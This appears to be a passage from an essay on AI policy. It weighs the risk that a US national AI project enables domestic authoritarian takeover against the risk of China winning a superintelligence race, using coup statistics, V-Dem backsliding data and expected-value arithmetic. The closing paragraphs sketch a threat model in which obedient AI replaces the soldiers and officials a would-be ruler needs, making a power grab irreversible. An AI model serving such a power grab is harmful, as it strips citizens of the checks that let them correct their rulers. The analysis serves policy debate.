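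Research on coups is reassuring about rich countries. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, 2011) counted 457 attempts, 227 of them successful, and most took place in poorer countries. *Modernization* (Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, 1997) found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, and the United States is several times richer than that.

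Generals have since become less of a worry than elected leaders who gradually take over the courts, the press and the election authorities, usually while claiming to obey the law. V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that measures democracy around the world, stopped counting Hungary as a democracy in 2020, when the country was well above the Argentine line.

Vanessa Boese, Amanda Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How Democracies Prevail*, found 59 episodes since 1993 in which a democracy declined substantially, and 36 democracies broke down as a result. The world had about 90 democracies in a typical year of that roughly 27-year period, so each had about a 1.5 percent risk of breaking down per year. That comes to about 6 percent over one presidential term and 14 percent over a decade, which is close to the break-even point of 15 percent.

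The United States is richer than the average democracy and has been democratic for longer, which suggests a lower number, but recent events suggest a higher one. In V-Dem's 2026 report, Nord and colleagues write that the country lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025 for the first time in more than 50 years. A liberal democracy, in their usage, has free elections and also courts and a legislature able to restrain the executive. *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* reports that the country's score on V-Dem's main index fell by 24 percent in one year and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries.

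The details matter even more for a national AI project. Aschenbrenner relies on Congress to help oversee The Project, but V-Dem's measure of how well the legislature restrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years. By this measure, that safeguard had weakened considerably within two years of his writing.

V-Dem's scores depend on the judgment of experts, who may be reacting partly to the mood around them. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little decline in democracy worldwide. Their article is a reason not to treat one year's score as precise, though it came out before the American drop and so can't show that the drop isn't real. Nord and colleagues themselves found that American elections remained stable, "for now".

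The chance of a breakdown over a decade is between 4 and 14 percent, depending on which part of this record one trusts. That is below the break-even point if China has a 20 percent chance of being first, and above it if China's chance is 5 percent. Many democracies that break down recover, which lowers the estimate because the model counts only control that lasts. But almost every ruler in these statistics needed soldiers, police and officials to obey him. AI could do much of their work, which would raise the risk, though nobody has data on what happens when it does.

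The evidence shows that a number that must stay near 0.05 for a strategy to make sense could easily be two or three times as high, though it doesn't show that Washington is more dangerous than Beijing.

### A race that voters can't run again

Defenders of putting China first can reply that the two mistakes aren't equally easy to correct, and that a country should first avoid the one it can't undo. Americans can vote out a bad president but not the Chinese Communist Party, and if the party wins a race for superintelligence, they may never get another chance to compete.

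There is good evidence for the first half of this. In *When Autocratization Is Reversed*, Marina Nord, Fabio Angiolillo and colleagues (2025) found that 73 percent of declines in democracy over the past 30 years were later reversed. In the large majority of these reversals, democracy recovered fully or ended up stronger than before. Brazil is one of the best-known recent cases.

The reply makes a big difference to the model. Suppose 0.05 and 0.12 are the chances of any American takeover, and voters and courts would eventually undo three-quarters of such takeovers. The chances of lasting control are then only 0.0125 and 0.03. The total danger is 0.13 without a national project and about 0.09 with one, so the project now reduces the danger by about a third.

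The reply holds only if losing the race is permanent, which requires that superintelligence give its owner a lasting monopoly and that China want to use one. If the loser could catch up in a few years, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, a lost race would be correctable too. The project also has to make a Chinese victory much less likely, and it might not if it provoked China into racing harder.

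Most of all, the reply depends on a takeover in the United States remaining reversible. The countries in the study recovered while their rulers still needed other people. The reply works well for a president who abuses his office while humans still run the army and count the votes, but it fails if he has obedient AI to do those jobs.

Forethought points out that if the leaders of a coup controlled only one country, other countries could stop them from locking in their rule. But it adds that a very large lead in AI might let them go on to control the rest of the world. An American victory in the race would remove the foreign governments most able to resist them. The more complete that victory, the more Americans would have to rely on their own checks, because anyone outside could do less to help if those checks failed.
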